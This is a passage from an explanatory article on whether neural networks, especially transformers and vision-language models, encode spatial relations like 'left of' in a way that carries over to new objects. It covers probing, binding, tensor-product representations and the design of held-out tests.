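# Do neural networks represent spatial relations as features that carry over to new objects?

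## What would it mean for a network to have a reusable feature for "left of"?

Spatial relations such as "left of", "above" and "behind" hold between two objects, and they mean the same thing for any pair. Someone who understands "the cup is left of the table" can apply "left of" to a lamp and a sofa without further instruction. Neural networks often correctly answer questions about such relations, from text or from images. A network that does this may have a general representation of "left of", or it may have learned about cups and tables, and separately about lamps and sofas. Correct answers alone don't show which, so distinguishing the two is a problem for mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations of neural networks.

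In "the cup is left of the table", the cup is the target, the object whose location is being described, and the table is the reference.

### Activations, directions and probes

Most of the networks in question are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words, pieces of words, or small patches of an image) and processes them in a stack of layers. At each layer and each token position it computes a vector of numbers, the activation, which runs to hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer adds its output to what is already there instead of replacing it, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it as a sum:

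h(layer ℓ) = h(0) + [Attn(1) + MLP(1)] + … + [Attn(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)]

Here h(0) is the token's starting vector, attention (Attn) moves information between token positions, and the MLP, a small network inside each layer, processes each position separately. Because these terms are added together, it is natural to think of an activation as a sum of parts, perhaps one for what an object is and another for where it is. The activation at the word "cup" can contain information about a table mentioned elsewhere only if attention has moved that information there.

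A direction is a fixed vector in this space along which some property of the input varies. The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent properties of their input as directions. In word vectors, for example, "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis (all features are directions) from a weak one (some are). The strong version is false, since some language models place the days of the week on a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, so Lee and colleagues want each claim limited to one model, one location in it, one feature and one dataset.

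Researchers can miss what a network represents if they test for a slightly different feature. In a transformer trained on Othello game records, linear methods separated black stones from white ones only 62–75% of the time, but separated "my" stones from "yours" 99% of the time at one layer. Similarly, a test for "left of" could fail if the network encodes something related, such as horizontal position.

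Researchers usually look for such codes with a probe, a classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. If it succeeds on examples it wasn't trained on, the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

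### Three formats

**A conjunctive code** gives each combination a vector of its own:

h = c(cup, left of, table)

If a network uses a separate code for each combination of objects and relation, the vector for cup-left-of-table shares nothing with the vector for lamp-left-of-sofa. O'Reilly and Busby, in *Generalizable Relational Binding from Coarse-coded Distributed Representations*, illustrate the idea with neurons that fire for a red triangle but not for a red square. Such codes keep combinations distinct, but the number of codes grows quickly. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, built test sentences from 61 objects and 6 relations. Covering every ordered pair of different objects in every relation would take 61 × 60 × 6 = 21,960 codes, and the network would have to learn each one from examples of that exact combination.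 For natural language as a whole, Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, consider a separate code for every pairing of a word with a grammatical slot and conclude that there would be far too many.

**A relation direction** is one vector that serves every pair:

h = cup + table + r(left)

Tehenan and colleagues define the ideal case: the vector for "right" is the negative of the vector for "left", and the vector for "above" stands at a right angle to both. Small numbers show why this format is reusable. Let cup = (2, 1, 0), table = (1, 3, 0) and r(left) = (0, 0, 1). Then "the cup is left of the table" gives (3, 4, 1) and "the cup is right of the table" gives (3, 4, −1). Put a lamp, (0, 4, 0), left of the table and the sum is (1, 7, 1). The third number gives the relation in every case, and nobody needs to know what the objects are. (The sum as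 written comes out the same for "the table is left of the cup", so a working version also needs some marking of roles.)

**Location codes that the network compares** involve no vector for the relation at the outset. Each object has its own activation, at its own token position:

h = object + x·v

The direction v is the same for all objects, and x is the object's horizontal position, counted from the left. Keep the vectors for cup and table, let v = (0, 0, 1), and put the cup at x = 2 and the table at x = 5:

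h(cup) = (2, 1, 0) + 2·(0, 0, 1) = (2, 1, 2)

h(table) = (1, 3, 0) + 5·(0, 0, 1) = (1, 3, 5)

Neither activation contains a relation. Subtracting the reference from the target gives (1, −2, −3). Its component along v is 2 − 5 = −3, and the negative sign means "left". If the two objects swap places, the component becomes 5 − 2 = +3, which means "right".

Several studies of vision-language models (language models that receive an image as tokens along with the text) use this difference. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) uses it to characterise each target and reference, and *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) notes that subtraction removes whatever the two activations have in common, such as a component for "kitchen scene". But the researchers do the subtraction, so a difference with the right sign shows that the network has the information needed for a comparison, not whether it makes one.

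The example also assumes that the vectors for cup and table have no component along v. If the cup's vector were (2, 1, 4), the cup at x = 2 would have a reading of 6, compared with 5 for the table, and the comparison would wrongly yield "right". So a location code can be shared by all objects and still give wrong answers for an object whose own vector has a component along v.

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, dealt with this by removing the object's own part before they measured anything. They placed each object in every cell of a 4 × 4 grid, recorded the activation at the object's name in a question such as "Is there a cup?", and subtracted that object's average over the 16 cells:

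Δ(object, cell) = h(object, cell) − average of h(object) over all cells

Then they averaged the remainders over objects and called the results spatial IDs. In the toy example, the average for a cup in columns 1 to 4 is cup + 2.5v, and subtracting it leaves −1.5v, −0.5v, 0.5v and 1.5v. A table leaves the same four vectors. Real activations never match this neatly, and an average over objects can be computed whether or not the objects agree. The averaging is therefore not evidence of a common code by itself. The spatial IDs also have to be tested on data that was not used to compute them. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026) reports that location codes of this kind carry over to held-out data in three models.

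The formats make different predictions:

| Format | A new object | A new pair of familiar objects | The two objects swap places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive code | No code exists, so answers fall to chance | Chance again, however often each object appeared in other pairs | An unrelated code takes over; the answer is right only if training covered the reversed arrangement |
| Relation direction | The usual relation component appears | The usual relation component appears | The relation component changes sign, in the same way for every pair |
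| Location codes, compared | The new object's location is available at once; the relation follows if the comparison works for any object | Both locations are available; the relation follows if the comparison works for any pair | Each object takes over the other's x, and the difference changes sign |

A network can use different formats in different layers. It might compare location codes from its early layers and represent the result as a relation direction in later layers.

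### Across objects is not yet across pairs

Much of the disagreement about spatial features concerns the two "ifs" in the last row of the table. One claim is that all objects share a location code, so the same v gives the position of a cup, a lamp and an untested object. A stronger claim is that all pairs share a relation code, in which one quantity means "left of" for any target and any reference.

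A network could satisfy the claim about objects but fail the claim about pairs. It might have a perfect v but learn one rule for cups and tables and another for lamps and sofas, each taking the two locations as input. Every location code would transfer, but the network would have no rule for a cup and a sofa. Or it might learn a rule that ignores the reference and gives "left" whenever the target's x is below 4. If every table in the training images is at x = 4, this rule never makes a mistake. But if the table is at 1 and the cup is at 2, the rule gives "left" even though the cup is to the right of the table.

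Real datasets allow this shortcut. *Discarded or Unreachable?* (2026) examines What's Up, a collection of photographs in which a small object sits beside a chair, an armchair or a table. The position of the small object alone settles which caption is correct, so a probe can separate left from right with no information about a second object. On images in which both objects move among the same positions, the left/right distinction disappeared from the single vector that summarises the picture. The formula that Kang and colleagues give for the model's preference between the words "left" and "right" has a related gap: it depends on the spatial ID of one object, and the reference does not appear in it. Taken literally, it describes "on the left side of the picture". (They offer it as a minimal sketch, and expect the real computation to be messier.)

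A relation code can also exist without any location code. A language model that receives only the sentence "the cup is left of the table" gets the relation but no coordinates. Where there are coordinates, we can distinguish a relation code from location codes by moving both objects the same distance to the right, which changes each object's location code but not the relation between them.

*A Perspective on Objects and Systematic Generalization in Model-Based RL* (2019) gives a reason to worry less about the gap between objects and pairs. Once a network represents objects in a common format, a function that compares, for instance, their sizes should be easy to learn and should generalise almost automatically to arbitrary pairs. That seems plausible for left and right too, since subtracting one horizontal position from the other works for every pair. But it assumes that the network learns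 the subtraction, which it can do without if it is trained on only a few pairs, or only on tables in the middle of the picture. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) sets a higher standard, under which a network should represent relations separately from objects so that the two combine freely. A relation direction would meet that standard, while location codes meet it only together with a general comparison.

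### Partial transfer, and codes that go unused

The table describes pure cases, but a trained network may mix them. O'Reilly and Busby trained a small network to answer questions about two objects in the same row or column of a 4 × 4 grid, including what was where and how the objects were related spatially. Some of its hidden units responded to mixtures of object, location and relation, while others coded location regardless of the object. The network had only 200 hidden units for 62,400 possible inputs, so it could not have given each input its own unit.

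Its transfer was partial as well. On familiar objects in new locations, it got about 80% right after training on a tenth of the possible inputs and about 95% after training on a quarter. On two new objects, errors levelled off at around 15% despite more training. That is far better than a purely conjunctive code would allow, but the test was fairly easy. The new objects were fresh combinations of the same eight features that made up the familiar ones, and they appeared only as targets, always beside a familiar reference, so the result is little evidence of transfer to pairs in which both objects are new.

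In any of the three formats, a network can contain a code that plays no part in its answers. Lee and colleagues treat "the network forms a representation" and "the network uses that representation" as separate claims that each need their own evidence.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image network to count shapes and found a mismatch between where probes could decode the count and where changing the activations affected the network's answer. In the final layers, probes on the tokens of individual shapes recovered the total count with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those activations with ones from an image with a different count (activation patching) did not change the answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, yet patching a single shape's token could change the answer from 1 to 2, even though that shape was present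 in both images. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar mismatch, in that the features a probe weighted most heavily overlapped only weakly with the features that affected the model's behaviour.

A probe might recover "left" from the table's token in the last layer even if the network's answer depends on something else. Barez and colleagues define a feature as something that both predicts the presence of a concept and has a causal effect on behaviour associated with it. By that definition, a direction that separates left from right in a probe is a feature for "left of" only if changing it also changes the network's answer. The feature is reusable if the same change works for pairs of objects that weren't used to find it.

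## Why does adding feature vectors together lose who is left of whom?

A single direction for "left of" could serve every pair of objects, but it doesn't mark which object is the target and which is the reference. Take very simple vectors, cup = (1, 0) and table = (0, 1), and let left = (2, 5). Then:

"the cup is left of the table" = (1, 0) + (0, 1) + (2, 5) = (3, 6)

"the table is left of the cup" = (0, 1) + (1, 0) + (2, 5) = (3, 6)

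The two scenes are opposites but get the same vector. Other numbers wouldn't help, because the order of the terms doesn't change a sum. Later layers can't recover who is left of whom either, because they receive the same input, (3, 6), for both scenes.

Making "right" the negative of "left" doesn't solve the problem. "The cup is right of the table" becomes (1, 0) + (0, 1) − (2, 5) = (−1, −4), while "the table is left of the cup", which describes the same scene, is (3, 6). So the same scene gets two different vectors. "The cup is left of the table" describes the opposite scene, but its vector is also (3, 6).

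This is a case of the binding problem, the difficulty of keeping track of which features belong together when several are active at once. Von der Malsburg's *Binding in Models of Perception and Brain Function* retells a 1961 example from Frank Rosenblatt, who invented the perceptron (an early neural network). A system has four neurons. One responds to triangles and one to squares, wherever they appear. The third responds to any object in the upper half of the view, and the fourth to any object in the lower half. An output neuron is meant to detect a square in the upper half, so it fires when the "square" and "upper" neurons are both active. If a triangle appears above a square, all four neurons are active and the output neuron fires by mistake. Von der Malsburg calls this merging of features the superposition catastrophe. People make similar errors when they see a display too briefly.

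*Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) uses addition to represent "and", where order should not matter because "the cup is red and the table is brown" means the same with its halves exchanged. Addition loses who is left of whom when the vectors being added (cup, table, left) don't already encode which object is on the left.

### Features for combinations, and why they run out

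One remedy is to give each combination of shape and position its own feature. *Binding via Reconstruction Clustering* (Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber, 2015) illustrates this with Rosenblatt's example, using the features triangle-top, triangle-bottom, square-top and square-bottom. These conjunctive codes remove the ambiguity, but the number needed grows quickly, and nothing carries over to a new shape such as a circle. Hummel and Holyoak (1993) described this as an inherent trade-off between systematic binding and distributed representations, in which many items share the same units.

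A version that needs fewer features combines each object only with its role. The network has cup-target and table-reference instead of "cup" and "table", so the two scenes above no longer get the same representation. For 61 objects, this takes 122 features, compared with 21,960 fully conjunctive codes.

Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, explain why this breaks down as soon as there are two relations. Their example is "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally", but a spatial one works as well. "The cup is left of the table and the lamp is above the sofa" turns on these features:

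cup-target, table-reference, left, lamp-target, sofa-reference, above

"The cup is above the sofa and the lamp is left of the table" activates the same six features. Four different descriptions share this set, since either target can go with "left" and so can either reference. The features could be made more specific (cup-target-of-left-of-table), but Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that a network would then need about as many of them as there are sentences in the language. Cup-target and cup-reference also have nothing in common except the word "cup" in the names we give them, so nothing the network learns about one automatically applies to the other.

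Fodor and Pylyshyn, critics of connectionism (an older name for the neural-network approach), made this part of a wider argument in 1988. They argued that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think that the cup is left of the table can also think that the table is left of the cup. In a "classical" system, which manipulates structured symbols, the symbol for a whole thought literally contains the symbols for its parts, and a rule can apply to the structure whatever the parts are. A system that can represent one of these thoughts can therefore represent the other. If a network instead has one node for each thought, training could produce one without the other. They accepted that a network could run a classical system, but in their view the classical system would then explain the thinking, and the network would only be its hardware.

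*On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* separates three tasks that the word "binding" covers. Segregation means dividing raw input into objects, such as deciding which pixels belong to the cup. Representation means keeping the cup's features separate from the table's, in a format that still allows comparison. Composition means combining the objects with a relation, so that "left of" applies to them in the right order. Most of the segregation is already done in a written description, where "cup" and "table" are separate words, but not in an image.

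### Tensor products

In *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, Smolensky keeps the sum but changes what goes into it. He uses one set of vectors for roles and another for fillers, the things that occupy the roles. He binds a filler to a role by multiplying every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector and arranging the products in a matrix. This operation is called the outer product or tensor product, written ⊗. He then adds up the matrices for all the bindings.

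Let target = (1, 0) and reference = (0, 1), and keep the vectors for cup and table. With a semicolon between the rows of a matrix, "the cup is left of the table" becomes:

cup⊗target + table⊗reference = [1 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 0 1] = [1 0; 0 1]

If the objects swap roles, the result is different:

table⊗target + cup⊗reference = [0 0; 1 0] + [0 1; 0 0] = [0 1; 1 0]

Multiplying the matrix by the target vector gives the object that is the target. In the first case, [1 0; 0 1] × (1, 0) = (1, 0), which is the cup. In the second, [0 1; 1 0] × (1, 0) = (0, 1), which is the table. Each number in the answer is a weighted sum of numbers in the matrix, so a linear probe could compute it too. To include the relation, we can add left⊗relation, where "relation" is a third role. The role vectors then need at least three numbers each.

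In this example each role has its own column of the matrix, but roles can also overlap. If reference = (0.6, 0.8), the first scene becomes [1 0; 0.6 0.8]. Multiplying by the target vector now gives (1, 0.6), the cup with some of the table mixed in. Multiplying by (1, −0.75) gives exactly (1, 0), the cup alone, because that vector is at a right angle to the reference role. Smolensky reports that every role has a vector that recovers its filler exactly, as long as the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. When more roles are in use than the vectors can keep distinct, interference between the fillers increases gradually. If each role has its own column, the fillers don't interfere, but no more roles can be added once the columns run out.

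Binding an object vector of n numbers to a role vector of m numbers produces n × m numbers, so the representation can become large. With 1,000 numbers per object and two roles of two numbers each, it has 2,000 numbers, which is manageable. If the role vectors are as long as the object vectors, it has a million.

Two relations at once make it worse. Suppose the lamp is also left of the sofa:

cup⊗target + table⊗reference + lamp⊗target + sofa⊗reference

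Multiplying by the target vector gives cup + lamp, and the same matrix would result if the cup were left of the sofa and the lamp left of the table. This is Fodor and Pylyshyn's problem again. Smolensky notes an equivalent difficulty with two-letter strings. Together, ax and by contain the same bindings as ay and bx, so no choice of vectors can make all four strings independent. His method can avoid this by binding each whole relation to a further role, such as "first fact" or "second fact", but each added level multiplies the size of the representation again.

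### Compressing the matrix

Vector symbolic architectures are schemes that shrink the matrix to the length of a single vector. Gayler's *Vector Symbolic Architectures Answer Jackendoff's Challenges for Cognitive Neuroscience* describes one that binds two vectors by multiplying them number by number, which amounts to keeping only the diagonal of the matrix. Another, Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations, sums the matrix along its wrapped-around diagonals, an operation called circular convolution.

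Gayler's version is easy to follow with vectors of 1s and −1s, because multiplying twice by the same vector changes nothing. Let:

cup = (1, 1, 1, −1) and table = (1, 1, −1, 1)

target = (1, 1, −1, −1) and reference = (1, −1, 1, −1)

Binding the cup to the target role gives (1, 1, −1, 1), and binding the table to the reference role gives (1, −1, −1, −1). Their sum is (2, 0, −2, 0). If the objects swap roles, the sum is (2, 0, 2, 0). The code therefore distinguishes the two scenes with four numbers, while the full tensor product would need sixteen.

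To recover the target, we multiply the first sum by the target vector. The result, (2, 0, 2, 0), is the cup's vector plus a leftover, (1, −1, 1, 1), from the table's binding. We then compare the result with each known object by multiplying matching numbers and adding the products. The cup scores 4 and the table 0, so we correctly pick the cup. But if the vocabulary included a lamp with the vector (1, −1, 1, 1), the lamp would also score 4 because its vector is the same as the leftover, even though that vector is at a right angle to both the cup's and the table's.

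Long vectors make such accidents rare. With random vectors of 10,000 numbers, the correct object scores about 10,000 on average, and the leftover from one other binding typically shifts a score by about 100, the square root of the length. Each additional binding adds noise, so a vector of fixed length can hold only a limited number of them.

Compression also leaves some ambiguities. Gayler gives the example of two stars, one little and one red. The sum little\*star + red\*star equals (little + red)\*star, which could also represent one star that is both little and red. His solution computes a label for each object from its features and binds all of the features to that label. Language makes this a large task. Gayler counts roughly 130 elements and 160 relations between them in the linguist Ray Jackendoff's analysis of "The little star's beside a big star". Binding by multiplication is fast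 and works for new combinations without training, but Gayler acknowledged that nobody yet had a system that could decide from arbitrary input which things to bind.

### Binding by timing

Von der Malsburg preferred to leave the features unchanged and group them by when their neurons fire. Neurons for the cup and for the target role would fire together, and a moment later neurons for the table and for the reference role would fire together. In the swapped scene the same neurons are active, but the cup neurons fire with those for the reference role, and the table neurons with those for the target role. In *The What and Why of Binding*, von der Malsburg (1999) traces the idea to work by Legéndy and Milner in the early 1970s and to his own fuller version of 1981.

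Grouping by timing lets new groups form immediately, without new neurons. But von der Malsburg concedes that the groups have to fire in turn, so only a few fit into the fraction of a second in which people often react. He suggests that the brain may use timing for unfamiliar situations and develop dedicated circuits for groupings that prove useful over the long term. Developing such circuits would mean moving from reusable codes to conjunctive ones.

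Artificial networks can imitate this use of timing with complex numbers, in which the size represents how active a feature is and the angle represents which group it belongs to. *On the Binding Problem* points out that if both objects are red, the single "red" feature has to belong to two groups at once, which is a problem for timing as well. These schemes also need units quite unlike those of standard networks, which is one reason current models don't use them.

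### What separate tokens solve

The simplest way to stop two objects' features from mixing is to store them in different places. *On the Binding Problem* calls these places slots and counts self-attention models, which include transformers, among the networks that have them. In a transformer each token has its own activation, so the features of "cup" and "table" needn't be added together. Two identical cups also stay separate, because they are two tokens. The same weights process every token, which encourages a common format that makes it possible to compare objects.

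Slots are closely related to tensor products, which put each filler in its own column when each role vector has a single 1 and is otherwise 0. But a transformer's slots belong to positions in the input, not to roles. The cup is the target in both "the cup is left of the table" and "left of the table is the cup", although it comes first in one and last in the other, so the network has to compute the roles from the words and their order.

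Word order itself needs a signal. If every token could attend to every other and nothing marked position, "cup" would get the same activation in "the cup is left of the table" as in "the table is left of the cup", since the sentences contain the same words. Many transformers solve this by adding a position vector to each token. That is only addition, and it works as a binding only as long as the tokens stay separate. In "the cup is left of the table" the nouns are the second and seventh words, so adding up their activations gives:

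(cup + p2) + (table + p7) = (table + p2) + (cup + p7)

The right-hand side is the sum for the reversed sentence.

Location codes in images, of the form object + x·v, have the same limitation. With the cup at x = 2 and the table at x = 5, the sum is cup + table + 7v, and it doesn't change if they swap places. So a location code can be reusable across objects and still lose the relation when two objects' activations are added with equal weight.

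Subtracting the reference's activation from the target's keeps the order that addition loses. We can think of the subtraction as a tensor product in which the target role is the number 1 and the reference role is −1. Two single-number roles can't be linearly independent, so we can't recover both objects exactly from the result, but the sign of its v component is enough to tell who is left of whom.

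But the model still has to give the target a plus sign and the reference a minus sign, and keeping the objects in separate tokens doesn't help with that. To answer a question, a transformer usually has to bring information about both objects to one position, which attention does by adding weighted copies of other tokens' activations. If it gives the target a weight of 0.7 and the reference 0.3, the two scenes yield (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7) and remain distinct. With equal weights, they both yield (0.5, 0.5). Alternatively, one attention head (one of several attention operations that run in parallel in a layer) could copy the target into one part of the activation while another copies the reference into a different part. Either way, the model must already have marked which object is the target and which is the reference, and researchers have looked for such marks in trained models.

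Images add a segregation problem, because a token does not always correspond to one object. A cup may extend over several patches, and one patch may contain part of the cup and part of the table. If the cup moves, its features turn up at different tokens. In *On the Binding Problem*, Greff and colleagues make this point about convolutional networks, an older type of image network that applies the same small feature detectors across the whole picture. They add that this arrangement keeps distant objects from interfering but ties each detected pattern to its place. Unlike a sentence, which has words for "left of", a picture has no patch for the relation, so the network has to compute it and store it somewhere.

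### Does systematic behaviour need explicit roles?

*Systematicity redux* states Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge as a dilemma: if neural networks can't explain systematic thought, they are inadequate as a theory of the mind, and if they explain it by implementing a classical system, they aren't an alternative to one. Smolensky's work on tensor products began as a response to this challenge, and he rejected the second half of the dilemma. In his view, a symbolic description can be useful and largely accurate even though the network never carries out symbolic rules one after another. The matrix for "the cup is left of the table" has cup and table as recoverable constituents, but the network processes it all at once, like any other pattern of activity.

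A defender of the classical view could reply that the vector for the cup isn't part of the matrix as the word "cup" is part of the sentence, because we can only get the vector out by multiplying. Also, a network whose weights produce tensor products would be systematic, but the same network with other weights would not, so its architecture doesn't explain why thought is always systematic. Many researchers proposed networks to meet the challenge, but *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) argued that it was generally unclear whether they did.

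Much of this dispute is about what counts as an explanation of the human mind. Whether a trained network can apply "left of" to new pairs of objects is a narrower question, and the answer depends little on whether we call a working role code an implementation of a classical system or an alternative to one. The relevant disagreement here is whether a network could behave systematically without any clean role code.

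The survey *On the Binding Problem* concludes that networks don't become systematic merely as a by-product of learning, although it accepts that a network could behave like a symbol system without containing explicit symbols. A plain feedforward network can avoid the superposition catastrophe by learning separate features for each object, but then the features have no common format and are hard to compare. Recurrent networks, which read their input step by step, developed a separate unit for each item when researchers trained them to remember several objects. The survey's evidence dates from 2020 or earlier, so it covers none of today's large models.

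O'Reilly and Busby's small network is a partial counterexample, since it answered most questions about new objects correctly without explicit slots for roles. According to the survey, such codes probably don't offer everything needed, and the network's remaining errors suggest that its solution is approximate. But an approximation may be good enough in practice, and it may improve with more varied training data. Instead of relying on training, some designers add a module that compares pairs of objects.

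Fodor and Pylyshyn stress that learning in neural networks depends on how often things occur together. Cups stand on tables far more often than tables stand on cups, so a network that relies on such associations should do well on "the cup is on the table" and badly on the reverse. The gap should be largest for pairs that nearly always appear in one arrangement. If a network instead assigns roles independently of which objects fill them, its accuracy should depend much less on how common the arrangement is, as long as it recognises both objects.

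## How can one test whether a relation code carries over to new objects?

The simplest test is to fit a probe on some objects and evaluate it on others, because a network that relies on familiar pairings should fail on unfamiliar ones. Success rules out a purely conjunctive code, but it doesn't show that the network has a relation direction or uses what the probe found.

### Which pairs to hold out

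Ten objects make 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs of a target and a reference. If we hold out 3 objects, the other 7 make 7 × 6 = 42 pairs for training. Another 42 pairs combine a familiar object with a new one, and the remaining 6 contain two new objects. Researchers should report accuracy on the mixed pairs and the wholly new pairs separately, because a probe that needs to recognise one of the objects could do well on the mixed pairs and fail on the wholly new ones.

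Holding out 3 of the 10 objects gives only 6 wholly new pairs, enough for a rough estimate at best. Holding out 5 gives 20 wholly new pairs but leaves only 20 for training. It is better to repeat the test with different sets of 3 held-out objects. There are 120 such sets, and each of the 90 pairs is wholly new in 8 of them.

A random split of sentences or images doesn't test whether a relation code carries over to new objects, because the same object pairs appear in both training and test sets. Suppose each pair appears in 20 images and a random fifth of all images goes into the test set. Almost every test pair also appears in about 16 training images. Even if the network had a separate code for every combination of objects and relation, the probe could memorise which codes go with "left" and still score well.

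In *Who Is Left of Whom?*, Song, Paperno and Gatt divide 2,484 two-object scenes into 1,512 for training, 324 for validation and 648 for testing. Because they split by scene, the same objects can appear in both training and test scenes, so success on the test scenes is weaker evidence of carry-over to new objects than success on held-out objects would be. The 36 objects combine six colours and six shapes, so even a held-out red square would share its colour and its shape with familiar objects. A stricter test would hold out a whole colour or shape.

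We can also hold out a pair of objects while still training on each object with other partners. The training set might include cups with lamps and tables with sofas, but never a cup with a table. Both orders must be left out, because "the cup is left of the table" and "the table is right of the cup" describe the same scene. If a probe can read new objects' locations but fails on new pairs of familiar objects, the network may have a shared location code but no shared relation code.

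In all of these tests, the held-out objects are new to the probe but not to the network, because a pretrained model's training data already includes many examples of objects like cups and tables. Showing that the network itself extends a relation to new objects requires control over its training data.

### How a probe can compute the relation by itself

Suppose a network has location codes and nothing else. A common kind of relation probe takes both objects' activations, placed side by side as one long vector. It multiplies the target's half by weights w₁ and the reference's half by weights w₂, and adds up the results:

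score = w₁·h(target) + w₂·h(reference)

The activations are h(target) = target + x_t·v and h(reference) = reference + x_r·v, where x_t and x_r are the horizontal positions. Nothing stops the probe from learning w₁ = v and w₂ = −v. If v has length 1 and the objects' own vectors have no component along it, then:

score = v·h(target) − v·h(reference) = x_t − x_r

A negative score means "left", as it did when we subtracted the table's activation from the cup's, but here a trained probe does the subtraction. With v = (0, 0, 1) as before, the probe's weights are (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, −1). Suppose we test it on two objects that weren't in the training set, a lamp (0, 4, 0) at x = 6 and a sofa (3, 1, 0) at x = 3. The side-by-side vector is (0, 4, 6, 3, 1, 3) and the score is 6 − 3 = 3, so the probe correctly classifies the lamp as "right" of the sofa.

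This probe would get all 6 wholly new pairs right, although neither activation contains a relation. It would still classify one object as being on the left if we took the cup's activation from one photograph and the table's from another. We can therefore test the probe on such spliced pairs, labelled by the objects' positions. If it is as accurate on them as on real pairs, location codes are enough to explain its success.

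In *Who Is Left of Whom?*, Song and colleagues subtract the reference object's activation from the target's, project the difference onto an extracted left–right axis and predict the relation from the sign. Accuracy was high on the extracted axes and close to chance on perpendicular ones. They conclude that the objects' locations are directly comparable, which is a claim about locations rather than a stored relation.

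### Designs that separate a relation from two locations

Probing only the target's activation prevents the probe from subtracting one object's location from the other's, but it changes what counts as a good score, because the target's location alone helps predict the relation. If the two objects are in different, randomly chosen columns out of six, a probe that uses only the target's column can get 80% right. A target in column 1 is always on the left, one in column 2 is on the left four times out of five, and one in column 3 three times out of five. Columns 4 to 6 mirror these odds for being on the right. If there are only two columns, the target's location gives the answer every time. Scenes with three objects in a row are better, because the middle object is to the right of one neighbour and to the left of the other.

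We can also detect the shortcut by moving both objects together. We could train the probe with both objects in columns 1–3 and test it with both in columns 4–6. A rule that depends on the target's column would answer "right" for every test image and be correct half the time, while a relation component would be unaffected. But this only works for a probe on a single activation. The side-by-side probe with weights (v, −v) would pass even without a relation component, because it subtracts the two columns itself and (x_t + 3) − (x_r + 3) is still x_t − x_r.

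A single activation can contain two location codes as well, if attention has copied the reference's location to the target's token. A probe could then subtract one from the other inside that activation. Four scenes with the same two objects can help here. Put the target in column 2 or 4 and the reference in column 3 or 5, and let s(2, 3) be the activation's component along the supposed relation direction when the target is in column 2 and the reference in column 3. Then compute:

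s(2, 3) − s(2, 5) − s(4, 3) + s(4, 5)

If s is the sum of one quantity that depends only on the target's column and another that depends only on the reference's column, the terms cancel and the result is 0. If s is +1 for "left" and −1 for "right", the result is 1 − 1 + 1 + 1 = 2, because the target is on the right only in the scene (4, 3). A stored signed distance, x_t − x_r, would also give 0, so a result of 0 doesn't rule out every kind of relation code.

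### Shortcuts through objects and words

Objects tend to appear in particular places, so knowing the objects can be enough to guess the relation between them. In *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) found that only 0.2% of captions in LAION-2B, a large collection of captioned images used for training, contained common spatial prepositions. Readers could often guess the preposition without seeing the image, as in "a house above water". Similarly, if mugs are usually on tables in a probe's training data, the probe can predict "on" from the mug alone. Holding out objects doesn't fully prevent this, because a bowl resembles a mug and tends to be in the same places. The remedy is to show every pair of objects in every relation equally often.

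Word order is another shortcut. If every question has the form "Is the cup to the left or right of the table?", the target is always the first noun, so a probe for the target may only detect which noun came first. Song and colleagues therefore add questions of the form "Relative to the table, is the cup on the left or right?"

The prompt may also contain the relation word. Tehenan and colleagues gave a language model sentences such as "The cup is above the table" and took the activation at the last token before the full stop. Attention can copy information about the word "above" to that token. Linear probes recovered the relation almost perfectly, but a trace of the word would produce the same result, and it would transfer to every new object because the word is always the same.

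A better prompt implies the relation without stating it. After "The table is right of the cup", a probe should find that the cup is on the left, although the word "left" never appeared. *Who Is Left of Whom?* lists three objects from left to right in some descriptions and from right to left in others. Every description therefore contains both "left" and "right", and the order of mention does not reliably match the order in space.

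### What'sUp and COCO-Spatial

Two sets of photographs recur in this research, and both are from What'sUp, a dataset by Kamath, Hessel and Chang. They photographed household objects with a camera on a tripod, moving only the objects between shots. The dataset has 820 images in 205 groups of four, and each group shows the same two objects in four different relations. Subset A (408 images) has an object on, under, left of or right of a table, chair or armchair. Subset B (412 images) has one object in front of, behind, left of or right of another on a black tabletop. The objects in subset B are closer in size than those in subset A, and neither object in a pair has an obvious usual place.

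Each set in What'sUp shows the same objects in four images, so a model can't score well on all four by habitually choosing one relation for those objects. Kamath and colleagues therefore count how often a model gets all four images right, and how often it gets an opposing pair right, such as a mug on a table and the mug under it. What'sUp is less suited to testing held-out objects, since subset A has only three kinds of reference object.

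COCO-Spatial contains 2,687 images from COCO, an existing set of everyday photographs with marked objects. Each image has two captions that differ only in the preposition. Some captions mention a single object ("on the left"), so they test location alone. Song and colleagues used only the two-object part, which has 440 object pairs in 295 images. The scenes are more varied than those in What'sUp, but nobody arranged them, so objects appear in their usual places.

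In 2023, the best of 18 models tested chose the right caption out of four for What'sUp photographs 47.8% of the time. Guessing would score 25%, and people an estimated 100%. *Who Is Left of Whom?* reported in 2026 that InternVL3.5-14B reached 96%, though on easier questions with only two possible answers. The photographs are now more useful for studying how models succeed than for showing that they fail.

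### Measuring transfer across conditions

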